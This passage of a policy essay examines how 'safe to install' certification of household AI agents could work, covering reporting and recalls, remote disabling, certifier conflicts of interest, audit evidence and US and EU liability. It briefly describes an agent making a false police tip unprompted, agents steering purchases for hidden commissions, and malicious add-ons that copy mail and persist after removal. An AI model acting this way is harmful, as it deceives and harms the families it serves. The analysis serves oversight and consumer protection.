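A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate only if it learns that something has gone wrong. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the duties of most US medical-device manufacturers, which include monitoring for harmful events, reporting corrections and removals, and recalling products that don't meet requirements. A consumer certifier could require similar reports by contract. Each report should give the agent's version, the tools involved, the harm, how many households may be affected and whether the fault is still active.

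Families should also be able to report failures directly to the certifier. Anthropic says its users' reports allowed it to find the faults in Claude Code, and a large number of users can reveal changes too small for a laboratory to detect. If 100,000 households each give their agent 20 tasks a day, a rise in serious failures from one in 10,000 tasks to two means 400 failures a day instead of 200. Even if families reported only 2% of them, reports would rise from about four a day to eight, and the certifier could notice within a week or so.

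When the harm is serious but the cause is unclear, the certifier should suspend the certificate during the investigation. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the lost reasoning. An agent that may be emptying mailboxes should not keep a "safe to install" mark for that long. A public register should show the suspension and the affected versions.

Reinstatement should require more than a clean new version. Google removed three extensions from its store, including Urban VPN Proxy, that had copied users' conversations with chatbots. The Hacker News reports that they returned after the developer released harmless versions in January 2026. A certifier should find out why the fault occurred and what happened to the data before reinstating an agent, then test it more often for a while.

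### Protecting people who already installed the agent

Withdrawing a product from sale doesn't protect the people who already own it. A kettle manufacturer has to ask customers to stop using a faulty kettle, but the vendor of a hosted agent can replace a faulty version for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Updates can also cause harm, as when QuickLens's owner used one to deliver a harmful version. The harness should therefore accept an emergency update only if it has a valid signature from the vendor, and the certifier should test the update as soon as possible. Restoring the old software doesn't remove what the faulty version wrote to the agent's memory, so someone has to check those entries.

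If no safe version is available, the vendor or platform can disable the agent remotely. In March 2026 Google did this to "Save image as Type", a Chrome extension with at least a million users. 9to5Google's *Your favorite image-saving Chrome extension was scraping your data for cash* reports that it disappeared from the store and stopped working on users' devices. The extension had been inserting its own referral codes to collect commissions on users' purchases. Android Authority's *This popular Chrome extension just got flagged for malware* (2026) adds that Chrome displayed a malware alert.

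Microsoft had reportedly removed the extension from its own store well before then. Accounts differ on how long Google took. TechSpot traces the harmful code to new owners in November 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft banned this malicious extension* cites a report that Google kept listing it for more than a year after establishing that it contained malware. A shared public list of withdrawn products would help stores act sooner.

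Disabling an agent can leave tasks half finished, for example if it has booked the ferry but not yet the campsite. The vendor should cut off the agent's access to mail and payments first, and leave the family a readable list of unfinished tasks. Where nobody can switch the agent off remotely, as with OpenClaw, the mail service and card issuer could still cancel its access tokens.

Users also need to know what to do next. The researcher who exposed postmark-mcp told Infosecurity Magazine that deleting the package from the public store did not remove it from users' systems, where it kept copying mail. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) told users to uninstall it, replace any passwords or keys they had sent through it, and check their email logs for hidden copies. A notice to families should give the same instructions in plain language and reach them without relying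 on the agent.

The harness could also check every installed add-on daily against public records of harmful packages. One such record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version of postmark-mcp. The check has to cover add-ons copied from other sources too. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* found that skills OpenClaw had deleted from ClawHub were still available in the project's public backup, which many people copied for their own use.

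Deleting the add-on may not be enough. Unit 42 describes early malicious skills that scheduled a task on the owner's computer to keep the attacker's connection open after the skill was deleted. A family that had installed one of these skills would also need instructions for removing the scheduled task.

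## Who issues the certificate, who pays and who is liable

A certifier that depends on vendors' fees has a reason to be lenient, because if it suspends the household agent's certificate, it may lose the vendor as a customer. A family can't tell from the mark whether the certifier was lenient. A vendor or issuer also has less reason to prevent failures if the law never makes it pay for them.

### Four possible issuers

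An app store could issue the mark as part of its review. Apple and Google usually take 15% or 30% of the price of subscriptions sold through their stores. At 30%, an agent that costs $20 a month would earn the store $72 a year from each household. A store that passed a weak agent would risk complaints and bad publicity, but few families would replace their phones over one bad app. Google also sells its own agent, which gives it a reason to review rival agents more strictly.

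When the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor earns a fee for each report and hopes to be hired again the next year, so it risks losing a client immediately if it is strict. If it is lenient, it risks its licence or reputation only when someone checks its work, as the weak SOC 2 reports showed.

An insurer collects premiums from vendors and pays claims, so it should lose money on a weak product. Insurers can also pay for tests themselves instead of charging the vendor. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. A carmaker can't avoid a bad rating by hiring a different laboratory.

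A public body is funded by taxes or registration fees, and its staff gain little from passing a weak product, but they may not check products carefully. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office submitted 20 fictitious products to Energy Star, the government's energy-efficiency label. The programme certified 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. It had relied largely on manufacturers' data, and later began requiring tests by accredited laboratories.

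| Issuer | Who usually pays | What it gains from passing a weak agent | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Developers, through commission | A share of the agent's sales | Reputation |
| Auditor hired by the vendor | The vendor | This year's fee and probably next year's | Its licence, reputation and any damages |
| Insurer | The vendor, through premiums | The premium | The claims it has to pay |
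| Public body | Taxpayers or registered companies | Less work and fewer complaints from industry | Public trust |

### AIUC's several jobs

As Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. AIUC also accredits the auditors, whereas outside accreditation services can check the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

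If the household agent narrowly fails AIUC's tests, AIUC can't issue the certificate yet and may also lose the sale of an insurance policy. It could run the tests again, decide that a fault was minor or, at the next quarterly revision, relax the requirement that the agent failed. There is no public evidence that AIUC has done any of this, but an outsider would struggle to notice because the people who could object mostly work for AIUC, the vendor or an auditor that the vendor chose.

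Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. This distinguishes AIUC from the rating agencies, which did not have to repay investors when highly rated bonds failed.

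The strength of the reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays. Sellers of insurance often pass most of the risk to larger insurers. In an invented example, passing a weak agent brings AIUC $100,000 in fees and insurance income and adds $300,000 to expected claims. If AIUC pays every claim, it loses $200,000. If it keeps the $100,000 and pays only a tenth of the claims, it makes $70,000. However, a larger insurer that carried the rest would have its own reasons to examine AIUC's tests. AIUC could largely settle the question by publishing the share of losses it bears.

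Timing weakens the incentive too. Fees come in this year, but a lawsuit over a leaked inbox may take several years, and a start-up that needs to grow may care more about the fees. Policies also have limits and exclusions, so the insurer may not have to pay for the worst losses.

The biggest gap for our family is that an insurer pays only for losses that lead to valid claims. If the agent sends a medical letter to a stranger and nobody notices, the insurer loses nothing. It also loses nothing if the vendor isn't legally liable, because a liability policy covers only what the vendor owes to others. A business customer with lawyers and a contract is much more likely to make a claim than a family that has lost $150 on a tent.

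Insurance still has an advantage over an ordinary audit because claims show what went wrong after the tests. An insurer that covers many vendors could learn which kinds of payment or add-on cause losses, then raise the premium or demand a new limit. AIUC would be well placed to add those lessons to its standard. That is a good reason to let an insurer help write the tests, though someone else could still run them and decide who passes.

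### Evidence from web seals and pollution audits

Nobody has yet published a study of whether certified agents are safer than uncertified ones, but there is good evidence about older certifiers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman studied seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. The best known came from TRUSTe, which charged the sites it certified.

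Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of members with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service whose software visited sites, downloaded their programs and signed up for their mailing lists to see whether spam followed. Among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy according to SiteAdvisor's data, compared with about 2.5% of the others, so sites with the seal were about twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

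Edelman attributes the certified sites' worse record to adverse selection, in which the people most eager to buy something are the ones the seller should least want as customers. The seal probably didn't make the sites worse. A well-known shop has little need for a seal, but a dubious one has a lot to gain from looking trustworthy, and TRUSTe's requirements were too weak to keep it out. Certified sites may also have differed in other ways, such as collecting more email addresses, but the gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. He also found that sites certified by BBBOnLine, a competitor with somewhat stricter rules, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

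Many families would probably install an agent from OpenAI or Google without a certification mark, but an unknown vendor may need one to sell anything. If the tests are easy, unknown vendors with bad products could be among the first to apply.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a randomised trial that provides stronger evidence about who should pay the examiner. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, much as vendors do for SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

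The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under different rules for two years. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to some plants without warning the auditor and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

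Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings sat just below the legal limit, which faulty instruments would not easily explain. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive honest reports.

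Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The difference therefore didn't come only from replacing bad firms with good ones. But the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

A certifier of agents could copy most of the Gujarat audit scheme. Vendors would pay into a pool, the certifier would pick a laboratory at random, and a second laboratory would repeat a sample of the attacks on the same version. The first laboratory would know that someone might rerun its 500 planted emails, just as the Gujarat auditors knew that someone might measure the same chimney again. Random assignment needs several competent laboratories, but only one company currently does the technical testing for AIUC-1.

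### What American law says about a company's agent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, has authority over unfair and deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea that a company could blame its agent. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that does what it is told, and criticised language that makes agents sound human as an attempt to shield companies. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which suggests the FTC would ask for an agent's logs.

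The comparison works well when a vendor designs its agent to steer customers towards a shop that pays the vendor. It works less well for Haiku's false police tip, since nobody had told the model to claim it had seen a suspect. Ferguson's remarks also describe how he reads existing law and don't create a new rule. He opposes new legislation for now, and in April he told lawmakers that the FTC shouldn't become an overarching regulator of AI, according to Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*.

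The FTC's earlier decision to set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, shows where the agency's enforcement may end. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it had reason to know of users' plans. The maker of a general tool therefore isn't responsible merely because a customer might misuse it. A vendor whose hosted agent sends the email itself is in a weaker position than Rytr. OpenClaw's maintainers, who publish code for other people to run, could rely more on the decision.

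The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) warns that steering an AI system's output against consumers' reasonable expectations may be deceptive, although truthful disclosure may prevent this. It mainly targets companies that alter their systems' output to comply with state laws, but the same reasoning could apply if the household agent recommends a $70 kettle because of a hidden commission.

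None of this gives the family its money back directly, because private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. The family would need to rely on state consumer law, a contract or a negligence claim. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, but it isn't clear that a purchase is "unauthorised" when the cardholder gave the agent the card.

Other laws have similar gaps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting on its own. Responsibility may also lie with the model's developer or the business that used it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it and leave nobody liable.

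Stanciuc describes two proposals in Congress that would assign liability differently. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would be liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' hacking capabilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even when they had been careful. A certificate could help a vendor under the Hawley-Murphy bill, as evidence that its restrictions were reasonable, but would be of little use under Trahan's draft.

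### Senator Warner's register of agents

The American proposal closest to a "safe to install" mark is Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). He published a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day and was pending there in late July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Warner will have to introduce it again.

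The U.S. Senate discussion draft would require large online platforms to let a user's chosen agent act for that user. In return, the agent's provider would register with the FTC and accept duties that no terms of service could waive. The draft forbids an agent to benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm or act against the user's reasonable expectations. It also bans using the family's data for advertising and requires records that the user can see. The hidden commission on the kettle would almost certainly break these rules, although AIUC-1's tests might not find it.

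The draft would allow the FTC to register providers that vouch for themselves, with an evaluation to follow within 180 days. An agent might therefore have access to people's accounts for up to six months before anyone assessed it, which is uncomfortably close to the old Energy Star procedure.

The FTC could also recognise private certifiers. A certificate from one of them would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent complied with its duties, meaning the FTC would assume it did unless someone proved otherwise. The draft excludes any certifier that a provider or large platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. This would rule out Apple and Google, but a certifier that got a third of its income from each of three vendors would still qualify. The draft also does not prohibit vendors from choosing their certifier, or certifiers from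 selling them insurance, so AIUC's combination of roles would apparently be allowed.

The draft counts a person who runs an agent for their own use as a provider. Read literally, it would require an OpenClaw owner to register with the FTC before their agent could use a platform's official connection. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the introduced bill is written for agents that enter through a separate interface and doesn't address those that operate the user's own browser. Much of what our household agent does could therefore fall outside the bill.

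The bill also doesn't decide who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than they expected. The bill does require the FTC to count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine, so a fault in a popular agent could lead to a very large fine. But the fine would go to the government, and the user would still have to pay for the hotel.

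### European liability and security rules

European law is clearer about who pays for some harms. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a vendor's servers. National laws must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person seeking compensation has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

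Proving even that much about a language model could be hard, so the directive lets a court order the vendor to disclose evidence. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Vendors also remain responsible for defects caused after sale by updates they control, which covers much of the drift that worries certifiers.

The directive covers only certain losses, however:

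| If a defect makes the agent... | Could the family claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Order the wrong medicine, and a child becomes ill | Yes, for the injury |
| Destroy family photographs | Yes, for financial losses such as the cost of restoring them |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket nobody wanted | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Send a medical letter to a stranger | Not for the loss of privacy alone, though data-protection law may help |

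The last two rows describe some of the most likely harms from an agent with access to a mailbox and a payment card. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt, which may protect volunteers who contribute to a project like OpenClaw. A company that builds a paid product from the same code would still be liable for that product.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers security, not compensation. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also design their products securely, fix vulnerabilities during a support period and apply the CE mark to declare that these products meet EU requirements.

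Most manufacturers can assess their own products. Manufacturers of "important" products, which include browsers and virtual assistants for smart homes, must either follow recognised European standards in full or have an outside body assess the product. These stricter rules could well apply to an agent inside a browser. A service that people use only through a website will often fall outside the Act.

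Even where the CE mark applies, it would mainly cover cybersecurity. An agent could meet those requirements and still delete the only copy of a tenancy agreement because it misunderstood a request. It's also unclear how regulators will treat prompt injection, since manufacturers are expected to fix vulnerabilities under the Act and no vendor can fully fix this one.

### Does a certificate protect the vendor or its issuer?

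A voluntary certificate gives the vendor only limited protection from liability. In an American negligence case, the vendor could present it as evidence of reasonable care, and the plaintiff could reply that the tests excluded add-ons or used an older version. Even Warner's bill would create only a presumption about the agent's duties. The EU directive provides no defence for holding a private certificate and doesn't let a vendor use its terms of service to exclude liability to the injured person.

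A certificate can also create a new risk for the vendor. If the vendor advertises its agent as "certified safe" but the certificate covers only drafting emails, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive and use the certificate's scope statement as evidence.

Families can sometimes sue the issuer too. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman had slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal. A California court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, even though it had neither made nor sold the shoes, because it had, for its own profit, encouraged the public to rely on its seal. A "safe to install" mark would invite families to rely on it in much the same way.

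Accountants have more protection, because New York courts since *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) have generally refused to hold merely careless auditors liable to everyone who might read their work, though other states' rules vary. Restricting a SOC 2 report to selected readers also limits who can claim to have relied on it. The issuer of a public mark would give up that protection, so it would probably want insurance and would charge vendors more.

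European courts have ruled on a certifier's liability for a far more serious product, breast implants. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled its implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the implants, but had to act if it saw evidence of a problem. The court left compensation to national law. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

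Regulators can also act against an issuer. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, the company whose seals Edelman had studied, of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 per missed recheck, which might well be less than an issuer would spend doing the work.
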